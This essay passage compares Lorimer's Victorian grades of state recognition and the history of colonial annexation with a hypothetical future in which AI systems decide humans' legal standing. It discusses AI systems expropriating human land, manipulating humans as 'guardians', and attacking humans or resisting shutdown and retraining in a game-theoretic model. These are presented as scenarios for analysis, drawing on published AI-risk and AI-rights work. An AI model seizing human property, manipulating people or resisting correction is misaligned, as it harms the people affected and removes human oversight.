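At first sight, the middle grade seems to have fared well. All four of its states in the table survived in some form, as did Persia, the fifth that Lorimer named. In Africa, by contrast, European governments took over nearly every people in his lowest grade within thirty years.

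Lorimer defined his middle zone as Turkey and the old historical states of Asia "which have not become European dependencies". The Mughal emperor and the king of Kandy (in Sri Lanka) would once have qualified, but Britain had removed both by 1883. Vietnam was becoming a French protectorate while Lorimer's book was in the press. Because his definition excluded states that had lost their independence, a place in the middle zone would appear to protect a state whether or not it did.

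### Counting states since 1816

Seven cases are too few to settle the question, but for a long time the larger counts unintentionally repeated the Victorian scheme. The standard academic list, from the Correlates of War project, includes a state before 1920 only if Britain and France both had diplomatic missions there. According to the Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*, a review of a book by the political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, this rule gives 23 states for 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. Butcher and Griffiths count about 219.

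Their data appear in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020). To qualify, a state needs at least 10,000 people, autonomy, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant outside powers. This gives 482 states between 1816 and 2016. An earlier version, described in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* (Griffiths and Butcher 2013), used a higher population threshold. It had 134 states in 1816 and the fewest in 1912. *Colonization* (Griffiths 2025) concludes that the world had more states in 1825 than it has now, and that European colonialism destroyed most of those that existed then.

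States that were full members could disappear too. The 2020 codebook's list of newly added cases includes a dozen small German states that ended in 1866, most of them when Prussia reorganised northern Germany. Prussia annexed Frankfurt, but its citizens became Prussians with a vote. Britain gave the people of Benin no comparable status after taking their kingdom in 1897.

Tanisha Fazal, another political scientist, uses a list somewhere between the two. In *State Membership in the International System*, she explains that she added states that had made treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France. In her essay *The Return of Conquest?*, she defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. By that definition Korea died in 1905, five years before Japan annexed it. She finds that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three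 years on average, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point.

So even among states with treaty relations, the risk was high. But her figures cannot show whether the middle grade was safer than the lowest, because her list leaves out peoples without such treaties. Survival is also a low standard for judging what a grade was worth, since her figures count China as surviving throughout, though for a century it could not try an Englishman for theft.

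The most direct evidence that standing mattered comes from Strang (1991), in *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion*. He found that political communities the Western powers recognised as sovereign were much less likely to become colonies than unrecognised ones. He thinks the balance of power explains this poorly, and that members of a community of mutual recognition treated each other differently from outsiders.

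### Whether standing or power did the work

Recognition may have depended on strength rather than civilisation, since the recognised states were also the ones that were hard to conquer. China had hundreds of millions of people and a working bureaucracy, and Japan had a national army by the 1870s. European governments sent envoys to such places because they could not easily rule them. Ethiopia got its treaty of independence less than eight months after defeating Italy at Adwa, and not because Italian lawyers had come to think better of Ethiopian courts.

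Power alone does not explain survival very well either. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, finds only a tenuous relationship between power and survival. Lemke, in *How States Die*, uses a broader definition of a state and finds that strength is unrelated to state death and that winning wars is not associated with longer survival.

These results are less strange than they sound, because a state's survival depends less on its total strength than on what a particular enemy can bring against it and how much that enemy wants the place. Luxembourg survived although it could not have beaten anybody, while the British conquered the Zulu kingdom, the strongest African power in its region. General measures of strength also tend to rely on things like population and industry, which are poor guides to whether an army had quinine and machine guns in 1890. Still, anyone who argues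 that power explains the survival of the middle grade has to show that it mattered in those cases.

Location has better statistical support as an explanation for state death. Fazal's main finding was that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to die, because each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) reaches the same result with a wider set of cases, and also finds that buffer states lose more of their wars. It finds no support for the alternative explanation that territorial disputes cause both a state's buffer position and its death.

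Korea, caught between China, Russia and Japan, fits this pattern. Siam doesn't, since popular histories usually say that it survived because it was a buffer between British Burma and French Indochina. But Fazal's *State Death* allows for rare cases in which something restrains the neighbours, as the Anglo-French agreement of 1896 did. A buffer is in serious danger unless its neighbours can trust each other not to take it.

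Burma, like Siam, was an old Buddhist monarchy with a court, an army, commercial treaties with Britain and envoys who had visited Europe. Lorimer did not name it, but it fitted his definition of the middle zone. In 1885 its king made a commercial treaty with France, and British officials and traders feared that French influence would follow. Britain invaded that November and annexed the country on 1 January 1886. Burma's fate was very different from Siam's, although their standing was similar. The simplest explanation is that Burma lay next to British India with no French troops in the way, and had already lost its coast to Britain in earlier wars.

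Treaties did not preserve Madagascar's independence either. Its queen's government had treaties with Britain, France and the United States, and had adopted Protestant Christianity. In 1890 Britain, despite its own treaty, recognised a French protectorate over Madagascar, and France recognised a British one over Zanzibar. France sent an army to enforce its claim in 1895 and annexed Madagascar the next year.

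Standing could be a source of power. Menelik could buy rifles from several countries, including Italy before he quarrelled with it. A government with a legation in London heard about threats earlier, and could borrow money or play one power off against another. Lobengula had signed away most of that freedom in 1888. Standing could also weaken a state, since the treaties that opened its legation often capped its tariffs. A study that simply held military power constant would miss both effects.

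Standing also put aggressors to some trouble. Before annexing Korea, Japan obtained British and American acquiescence and then a signature from Korean ministers. Italy prepared a file on Ethiopian slavery. Governments do not usually do this over rights that nobody takes seriously, though in both cases the trouble was fairly small compared with what the aggressor stood to gain.

### What evidence could separate them

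The best test of what a grade was worth would compare peoples who were similar in strength, distance from the coast, disease and resources, but differed in their treaty relations before anyone tried to conquer them. Butcher and Griffiths have collected some of the data this requires. For states before 1920, mostly those missing from the older list, they record population, location, how each state ended, and whether there is evidence of diplomatic relations with a European power.

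This measure has at least two problems. A zero for diplomatic relations means that the researchers found no evidence of them, and small, weak or short-lived states probably left less evidence. This would make unrecognised states look more fragile than they were. "Diplomatic relations" also covers very different things, from a treaty of commerce negotiated in London, which is a sign of some standing, to a treaty of protection signed under threat from a gunboat, which may be the first step of a conquest. Someone would have to read and date the treaties to tell them apart.

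Another approach is to compare the same state before and after its grade changed, while its army stayed the same. Hawaii in 1843 comes close. A single British frigate seized it in February, and Hawaii was no stronger by December, yet Britain never tried again. But the British government had not ordered the seizure, so even this comparison is imperfect.

Cabinet papers would help more than another list of states. Governments often considered annexing a place and decided against it, and they usually wrote down why. If ministers said that a treaty forbade annexation, that is evidence that the place's standing protected it. If they said that the French would object or that the Treasury would not pay, the evidence points to rivalry or cost instead. Historians would have to look especially at these rejected annexations, which fewer books cover.

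The period after 1945 is a rougher test, because the rules changed for everybody. Fazal and Griffiths (2014) argue in *Membership Has Its Privileges* that belonging to the society of states brought few benefits before 1945. Their example is Morocco, which entered the system in 1856 and became a French protectorate in 1911 (the treaty dates from 1912). Between a fifth and two-fifths of states had an alliance in the nineteenth century, and four-fifths did by the middle of the twentieth.

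After 1945 they count only two violent state deaths, South Vietnam and Kuwait, and 140 births. The new states were also far weaker, scoring about a tenth as high as older states on the usual index of military and industrial capability. If power protected states, these new ones should have died first.

This is the strongest evidence that legal standing can protect the weak, but it is not conclusive. Nuclear weapons and the Cold War also made conquest more dangerous, and occupying a hostile population had become more expensive. Fazal and Griffiths give much of the credit to American support for the rule against conquest. They describe the benefits of the League, which lacked that support, as mostly symbolic. Its Covenant promised Ethiopia much the same protection, but Italian troops reached Addis Ababa seven months after crossing the border.

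## What graded standing for humans among AI systems would mean

The society of states gave Siam and China some legal powers and withheld others. A society of AI systems with its own rules on property, contract and force could treat humans the same way. Applying Lorimer's grades to humans' standing among AI systems is only an analogy. Writers on AI rights mostly ask instead what standing humans should give AI systems.

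### Three grades for humans

With full standing, humans would have an equal say in making the rules and equal access to whoever enforced them. With partial standing, they could own property, make contracts and complain about breaches, but AI tribunals would decide their disputes with AI systems, and humans would have no vote. With natural standing, AI systems would owe humans protection from needless harm and could govern them as guardians.

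An equal say is hard to define when one side can copy itself. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman point out that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. If an AI system could copy itself a million times before an election, one vote each would give humans very little influence. Full standing for humans would probably have to mean a fixed share of the votes, perhaps half. Lorimer would have objected to this, since he thought it absurd to treat Montenegro as Russia's equal.

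Partial standing for humans would be somewhat worse than China's position in 1880. Chinese magistrates still tried Chinese defendants, whereas AI tribunals would hear every dispute between a human and an AI system, whichever side sued, and human courts would hear only disputes between humans.

### A town in the way of a power plant

Suppose a town of 3,000 people owns a valley of farmland, and a group of AI systems wants to build a power plant there to run more computers.

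If the townspeople have full standing, the AI systems have to persuade them to sell or rely on a compulsory purchase law. Human legislators helped write that law and may have insisted on proof that no other site would do. Human and AI judges hear the case together, and if the AI systems start digging before the judgment, the town can have the police stop them. The town may still lose, as landowners have often lost to railways.

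With partial standing, the town still holds a valid deed, so it can refuse the first offer and hold out for free electricity. But AI legislators can widen the law of compulsory purchase without asking any human, and an AI tribunal then decides whether the plant is necessary and what the valley is worth. Even an honest tribunal may count only the market value of the crops, because the law it applies gives no weight to a family's attachment to a farm. The town can appeal, but only to other AI judges.

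Procedure could hurt the town as much as the law itself. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. An AI tribunal running at a thousand times human speed would experience a thirty-day appeal period as about 82 years. AI legislators would want shorter deadlines, and one that felt like six months to them would give the town a little over four hours.

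If the residents had natural standing, AI law would not recognise their deeds, so the AI systems would not have to buy the land. They would not be allowed to flood the valley with people still in it, because they could avoid that harm by moving the residents out first. As guardians, they might rehouse everyone comfortably and provide better doctors than the town had. But the AI systems would judge for themselves how much they needed the plant, and therefore which harms were needless. If a farmer refused to leave, Lorimer's rules on coercion would let them carry her out, using no more force than they thought necessary.

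| What the townspeople can do | Full standing | Partial standing | Natural standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the valley | Yes | Yes | No, though guardians may let them use it |
| Refuse to sell | Yes, unless a law they had a say in overrides them | Yes, unless a law made by AI systems overrides them | No |
| Sue the AI systems | Before human and AI judges | Before AI judges | No, though they can appeal to their guardians' goodwill |
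| Vote on the land law | Yes | No | No |
| Expect protection from needless harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the guardians decide what is needless |

Whatever their grade, the residents could end up living somewhere else, with a power plant in the valley. The grade determines what the AI systems have to do first and who can stop them if they don't do it.

### Whether humans would pass Lorimer's test

Lorimer tested whether a community was willing and able to return the recognition it claimed. He presumed that it was willing, and AI systems applying his test would presume the same of humans.

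AI judges who followed Lorimer could cite human law against humans' claim to recognition. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question classifies AI systems as objects, which hold no rights. If the judges took humans at their word, as Lorimer did with creeds, they would conclude that humans were claiming a recognition they refused to give AI systems.

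Humans could fairly reply that refusing to recognise today's systems may be correct. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) take the possibility of future AI persons seriously but judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood. The town might also have a long record of paying AI suppliers on time, which would be better evidence of its will than a statute passed in the capital. And humanity has no single government, so if one country recognised AI persons and another banned them, a test of "human" willingness would penalise the first for the second's policy, much as Lorimer judged every Muslim state by his reading of the Koran.

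Humans are more likely to fail the test of reciprocating power, at least in part. They can own land, keep a contract and respect a neighbour's boundary, but they might be unable to judge a technical dispute between two AI systems or enforce a ruling against one.

Humans might also be unable to check what they were agreeing to. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two parties that distrust each other could build one together so that both understand it, but this fails if either cannot detect a flaw the other has hidden. The less capable party could instead design the bot, if it is able to, and let the more capable one inspect it. Humans might be unable either to detect hidden flaws or to design the bot themselves.

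That would be a real incapacity, but it gives AI systems no good reason to take away the town's vote. Someone who cannot tell whether the other side is cheating needs more protection. If humans cannot judge disputes between AI systems, that is a reason to keep them off those cases, but it has little to do with whether they should help decide what happens to their own valley. Lorimer's test did not separate these abilities, so a community that lacked one could lose a whole grade.

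### Ultimate will and informed wishes

If the residents objected to moving, guardians who followed Lorimer would set the objection aside as the residents' proximate will and act on what the residents would supposedly want later. Some proposals for AI sound similar. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. In his simplest example, someone chooses box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B.

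Lorimer's and Yudkowsky's ideas both allow a powerful agent to act on wishes that people do not currently have. But Lorimer used the guardian's wishes to judge what its ward would come to want, whereas Yudkowsky started from the person's own aims. In Yudkowsky's example, a man already wants a diamond, and the AI only corrects his mistake about where it is. Yudkowsky also cared whether different people's improved wishes would agree, which Lorimer ignored.

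In many cases nobody needs to guess what people would want if they were better informed. Suppose the residents oppose the plant because they wrongly think it will poison their wells. The AI systems can show them the evidence and ask again. If they still refuse because their parents are buried in the valley, the evidence has not revealed a hidden wish to leave. The AI systems might still argue that other people need the electricity more, but then they are overriding the residents for someone else's benefit, and should say so.

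The two ideas become more alike as the imagined change in people gets larger. A resident who can confirm a claim about well water can hardly confirm one about what she would want after a century of education. The AI guardians could also make their own forecast come true by predicting that the residents would come to love their new town and then influencing them until they did. Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade, and that people whose motives have changed may not want to change back.

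Bostrom and Shulman suggest safeguards such as "guardian AIs" that would protect a person from more persuasive systems. This is nearly the opposite of guardianship in Lorimer's sense, because the person still makes the decision. For digital minds, they suggest that an earlier saved version could review the effects of a change and approve or veto it, whereas in Lorimer's account the later self makes the final decision. Humans have no saved versions, but a few families could try the new town for a year and report back before the rest voted.

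### Whether superior minds could count for more

AI systems might also defend a low grade for humans by claiming to matter more morally. Philosophers have debated a similar claim, mostly about enhanced humans. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, sets out the dispute and replies to Allen Buchanan, who doubts that anything could have a higher moral status than a person.

Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and be held to account is a person, and being better at these things does not raise their moral status. Enhancing these abilities further would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral status". On this view, a far cleverer AI system that was also a person would be the townspeople's moral equal, just as a barrister is the moral equal of a client who cannot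 follow the case.

Agar replies with a distinction he takes from Thomas Douglas. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement changes status, while beyond a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students of varied ability in the same intermediate Spanish class and sends much better ones to the advanced class. If all adult humans fall within one such band, their equality with each other does not prove that they are equal to a mind far outside it. This is fair, but as Agar says, it does not settle whether a higher band exists.

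Another objection is that persons are already inviolable, so a higher status could add nothing. Agar replies, drawing on the philosopher Jeff McMahan, that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would accept the sacrifice of a few nuclear workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. If saving some number of innocent people would justify killing one innocent person, saving the same number might not justify killing a being of higher status.

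Buchanan's remaining challenge is that nobody can describe what would earn this higher status. Agar expects this, because a being that fully understood the relevant kind of reasoning would already be capable of it. He suggests that humans should in principle defer to sincere, cognitively superior beings on the question, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.99 recurring equals 1.

The comparison with mathematics is weak because a mathematician gains nothing if 0.99 recurring equals 1, and other mathematicians can check the proof. AI systems that reported their own higher status would benefit from the claim, and humans could not follow their reasoning. Agar accepts that higher beings might be right to redirect suffering from themselves to lower ones, who would notice it without understanding the justification. But the townspeople would notice the same thing if the AI systems were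 simply exploiting them. The AI systems' sincerity would not show that the treatment was justified, since Lorimer also seems to have been sincere.

Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating such beings. He describes them as especially needy, with needs that should take precedence over ours, and says nobody has a duty to create them. This advice would not help a town where they already lived.

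Douglas (2013) also thinks Buchanan's reply fails, but offers a different reassurance. Creating beings of higher status might make ordinary humans less immune to permissible harm without worsening the overall distribution of immunity across all beings. That bears on whether creating them would be unjust overall, but it would not console a farmer who had lost some of her own protection. Jesse Gray argues instead that radically enhanced beings would have a lower moral status than we do. A theory of status is a poor basis for a land law when opinion is this divided.

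AI systems could make a strong claim to the valley without having higher status. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish a "super-patient", which has superhuman moral status, from a "super-beneficiary", which gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. They accept that the idea of super-patients is controversial and rely mainly on super-beneficiaries. They argue that if the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy was scarce.

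*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper seems to conflate two possibilities. One digital mind might benefit more than any human could, or many digital minds might together outweigh a few humans. The difference matters to the town. If the power plant would keep a million ordinary minds running, the residents face the kind of claim that hungry refugees might make on a rich valley. Such a claim may justify taxing the residents or even buying them out, but nobody thinks it gives refugees a higher rank or takes away the residents' vote. AI systems could also strengthen their claim whenever they liked by making more copies.

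Bostrom and Shulman think that both sides could get most of what they want. In their example, super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. For someone who cares only about total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be at least 90% as good as humans having everything, because advanced AI would create so much wealth. This is a good argument against leaving humans destitute, but not for letting the residents keep this particular valley, since guardians could offer them a larger one elsewhere and stay well within the 0.01%.

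The AI systems might accept the residents as moral equals and still not give them equal powers. Bostrom and Shulman note that equal status does not require equal treatment, and that a society might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication. AI legislators could use the same principle against humans, arguing that human voting was too slow for an economy that changed every hour.

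### Personhood granted in parts

The law often gives someone some of a person's powers without the rest. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), treats personhood as a bundle of separate elements. An infant, for example, can own a house but cannot sell it. In 1882, the year before Lorimer's treatise, Parliament let married women in England and Wales own property separately from their husbands and sue in their own names. No woman could vote in a parliamentary election until 1918, so for 36 years these wives had something like partial standing in their own country.

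Alexander, Simon and Pinard describe a much sharper division, in which most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. They quote a New York judge who found "no 'in-between' position of personhood" in a 2015 case about chimpanzees. They also describe two mutually exclusive kinds of legal person. Natural persons, such as humans, exist whether or not the law acknowledges them, while fictional persons, such as companies, exist because the law creates them.

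The two accounts can be reconciled. A court may have to decide whether something can hold rights at all, but the rights of those who qualify can still vary, as they did for the London wife. Humans with partial standing would clearly be legal persons. Natural standing is more worrying, because the law can protect something from needless harm without treating it as a person. Cruelty laws protect dogs this way, though their owners can still buy and sell them. Lorimer insisted that peoples in his lowest grade had rights, but humans who could not own anything or bring a claim would be in much the same legal position as a well-protected animal.

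A human with partial standing would have nearly the same powers as a company, which can own property, make contracts and sue but cannot vote. Alexander and Simon mention other scholars who propose corporate personhood for AI systems so that humans and AI systems can trade and bargain. So some lawyers are already considering giving AI systems roughly the standing that AI systems might one day give humans.

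Humans would hold that grade less securely if it took the corporate form. Alexander and Simon explain that a state can dissolve a company at its discretion but cannot revoke a natural person's fundamental rights. If AI legislators had created the town's standing, they could abolish it, and the residents would have no legal complaint. If they had only recognised a standing that humans already had, abolishing it would be a violation that the residents could complain of, though they might still have no court to hear them. Alexander and Simon concede that states can block people's access to their rights by refusing to recognise their legal identity, and Lorimer's theory had the same gap.

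Even humans can lose some of their liberty for public safety, through quarantine or detention before trial. Alexander and Simon use these precedents to argue that the law could require a dangerous AI system to have an off-switch even if the system had rights, as long as the switch only suspended it and somebody regularly reviewed the decision. AI legislators could apply the same reasoning to the town, and take over the valley during an energy shortage with a hearing and a date for review. This would be better than guardianship with no fixed end. But a farmer kept off her land for twenty years would have lost that time from her life, whereas a suspended AI system can resume exactly where it stopped.

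## Whether AI systems would grant humans a middle standing and keep to it

AI systems strong enough to seize the valley would need a reason to buy it instead. *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi of Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, proposes that humans let AI systems earn wages and own things. Assadi thinks the systems would then depend on the same property law as humans, so robbing humans would endanger their own holdings.

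He expects AI systems to end up with most of the world's wealth, while humans live on rents and dividends. Humans would then have the property rights that go with partial standing, though he leaves open who would make the laws.

### The fear of being next

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't amend the constitution and share out Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They would easily win a war against Alaska. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing.

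Assadi's historical example is Soviet Russia from 1918 to 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned grain. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures cannot account for the whole collapse.

Filan objects that property rights are valuable because people need them to do useful work. If humans no longer produced anything, AI systems could take their property without losing any output. An AI system that still did useful work could reasonably conclude that only those who produced nothing risked losing their property.

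Assadi answers by imagining three kinds of AI system: A (the weakest), B and C (the strongest). The A systems can see that better systems will one day make them useless too, and that they will then live on their savings, so they don't want a rule that the useless lose their property. The C systems may have nothing to fear, but if they robbed the humans, the A systems might strike or demand higher pay.

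Filan points out that C systems could destroy the A systems and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas conquerors of Alaska could not turn it into copies of themselves. Assadi replies that the A systems could wreck their computers first. He also thinks small, cheap models will always suit some simple work, so the C systems would only have to build more of those models.

The argument assumes that there will be many AI systems of different abilities, that most of them will expect to fall behind, and that they will act on this rather distant fear. People already have a similar reason to treat animals well, since future AI systems might follow their example, but Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi says that animals don't respect anyone else's life in return, and that most people have never thought about future AI systems. The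 second point hardly applies to people who work on AI risk.

Belgium, Portugal and the Netherlands were the society of states' equivalent of the A systems, weak members with good reason to worry about their neighbours. On Assadi's reasoning, they should have opposed the treatment of China and of African rulers because it set a dangerous precedent. Instead, all three held consular jurisdiction in China and ruled colonies. They seem to have assumed that how Europeans treated peoples outside Europe had no bearing on how stronger European states might treat them.

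When Italy attacked Ethiopia in 1935, Haiti's delegate to the League of Nations, Alfred Nemours, voiced the fear that Assadi describes. He warned the other members that "one day we may be somebody's Ethiopia". American troops had left Haiti only the year before, after occupying it for nineteen years, so he could easily imagine his country in Ethiopia's place.

Assadi's own illustration fits this pattern. Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for his lines about failing to speak out for others, supported Hitler at first. By Assadi's account, he turned against the regime when it began persecuting Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The weak may well defend people they regard as like themselves. This would protect humans only if the A systems saw humans as weak like themselves and did not see the C systems as fellow AI.

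### What conquerors left in place

Writers on AI risk often point out that technologically stronger societies have conquered weaker ones and taken their land. Assadi replies that the conquerors seldom took everything. After the conquest of Mexico, members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. Some Indian princely houses kept their estates throughout British rule, and Hyderabad's ruling family lost its estates only in 1948, after the British left. The Mongols considered turning conquered Chinese farmland into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that taxing the farmers would bring in more revenue.

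When Filan asked why the Spanish had ennobled Aztec royalty, Assadi said that it made the country easier to run. AI systems might not need human intermediaries. The arrangement also did much less for ordinary Mexicans, who owed tribute and labour to their new masters, so a conquest can be a disaster for most of the conquered even if it falls well short of total expropriation.

India supports Assadi's theory better than he claims. In the decade before 1857, the British annexed a series of Indian states, several of them because the ruler had died without a natural heir. Some of the dispossessed royal families then joined the rebellion of 1857. The next year Queen Victoria promised the remaining princes that Britain wanted no more territory and would respect their rights, and Britain largely kept that promise. Its officials had learnt that annexing some princes' states frightened the other princes,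 whose help they needed. But they had learnt this from a war, and the princes had soldiers and revenues to offer.

The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest. Assadi calls this a semi-coerced sale, and thinks it was economically rational though not necessarily just.

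The Cherokee did what Jefferson had asked, and in 1827 they adopted a constitution similar to that of the United States. White settlers invaded their land anyway. The Supreme Court held in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force there, but President Andrew Jackson backed removal. In 1838 the army drove most of the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

Assadi considers Jackson's policy irrational even on selfish grounds, because it taught peoples further west not to trust American treaties and so made later wars more expensive. This may be true of the United States as a whole, but the settlers in Georgia got the land at once, while other people paid for those wars, often decades later. An AI system might make the same choice if it could keep what it seized and leave others to deal with the damage to trust.

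Filan draws a different lesson, that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. He imagines each AI system having a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property. If 100 systems decided independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 39%, and with 500 it is about 92%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but thinks AI systems might police each other, as the United States should have policed its settlers. That comparison isn't reassuring, because the man responsible for policing the settlers agreed with them.

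Assadi accepts that taking everything was plausibly rational in one case, the British colonisation of Tasmania. Colonists killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants in the 1820s and early 1830s, and the government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. He thinks this happened because the gap in technology was enormous and the two sides had never shared a system of property.

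He also makes the doubtful claim that the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate. The governor's agent, George Augustus Robinson, spent years persuading the surviving groups to leave their land. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it. So they could make an agreement but had no way to enforce it. Descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today, many from families founded by Aboriginal women and sealers.

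### Property for insiders only

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that robbing humans would make AI systems distrust each other. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his hen concludes that he will steal from his neighbours. Two AI systems could similarly agree that "This is mine, and that is yours" without agreeing that anything belonged to humans.

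They expect AI systems to have ways of building trust that humans lack. The systems might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were honest, or jointly build another system to represent them. Assadi doubts that this would work so smoothly, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and rational parties still fail to reach agreements when they have secrets or cannot guarantee that they will keep their commitments.

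Nobody knows yet which of them is right about AI minds, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't really need such exotic methods. Victorian governments could not read each other's minds and deeply distrusted each other, yet they kept one set of rules for Belgium and another for China.

The hen is a weaker part of their case, since she cannot sign a contract or complain about a breach. Assadi borrows an argument from the researcher Katja Grace, who thinks humans don't trade with ants mainly because humans can't talk to ants. If ants understood wages, people would hire them to clean pipes. Filan wonders whether AI systems might use forms of organisation that humans could understand no better than ants understand joint-stock companies.

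Assadi replies that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure either, and Amazon leaves his stall alone. But the ice-cream seller and Amazon are both subject to courts that neither of them runs, whereas humans with partial standing would have to rely on courts run by AI systems.

Slave societies are a better example than hens, because everyone in them could talk, work and trade. In the American South before the Civil War, courts carefully protected white people's land and debts while treating enslaved people as property. This lasted for generations, and white owners did not conclude that they would lose their own rights next, because they expected the racial boundary to stay where it was. The boundary between humans and AI systems could be at least as clear.

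Free Black people in the South had something close to partial standing. In most slave states they could own land and make contracts, but they could not vote or testify against a white person. After Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia in 1831, the state's legislature debated ending slavery, decided against it, and tightened the restrictions on both free and enslaved Black people. In 1859 Arkansas ordered its free Black residents to leave or face enslavement, and white people's property was no less secure as a result.

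Assadi draws a different point from the Virginia debate, when someone compared keeping slaves to keeping tigers, because the owner might profit but the neighbours were at risk. He thinks companies that own AI systems would put everyone else at similar risk, and that giving AI systems rights would reduce it. He also expects future conflicts to divide mixed groups of humans and AI systems, unless humans unite the AI systems by denying them rights. This seems plausible while humans and AI systems work in the same firms and need each other. It is harder to see what would hold a mixed group together once its human members had nothing to contribute.

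### Conflict as a prisoner's dilemma

Besides fear of a precedent, the profits of trade could be a reason for restraint, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They model humans and AI systems as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, and for humans it includes shutting an AI system down or retraining it. The table gives the AI systems' payoff first and the humans' second.

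| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI systems leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, attacking back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 from peace.

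Salib and Goldstein first consider protecting AI systems from the worst treatment, such as needless deletion, while letting their owners keep them at work. Suppose this protection is worth 1,500 to the AI systems and lowers the humans' payoff by the same amount. AI systems that obey now get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans who exploit them get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving them alone. The result is peaceful but grim, because the AI systems are still exploited.

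It is also fragile, because no amount of protection works if the reward for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI systems need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, but giving them that leaves humans with less than 2,999, so humans no longer gain by exploiting them. Salib and Goldstein add that the AI systems would have reason to doubt any such promise, since humans would be better off breaking it.

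They prefer to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. A contract never to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 bargains each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

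That calculation gives a bargain in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just require more bargains, but this is too optimistic. If each bargain is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking is worth more. The argument may still hold, but only if the parties are patient or trade quickly. If they made billions of bargains in a short time, the discount per bargain could be much smaller.

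It also requires that neither side knows when trade will end. If AI systems could predict when humans would run out of things to sell, they would have a reason to attack before then.

Salib and Goldstein support the model with research on trade and peace. They cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict, and a study that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traditionally traded with each other.

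The model's players can only trade or fight to the finish, which leaves out what Britain did with China. Britain traded with China, fought two limited wars for better terms, and went on trading. Trade gave Britain plenty of reason to coerce China, though none to destroy it. The treaties that followed those wars put China in the position Lorimer called partial recognition.

Filan suggests a similar possibility to Assadi, that AI systems might take a tenth of human property without wiping anyone out. Assadi expects wars and some expropriation. He puts the risk of outcomes like extinction or human slavery at roughly 5 to 10% if humans follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. A world in which humans lost a series of limited wars might not count towards either figure.

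### When AI systems do the granting

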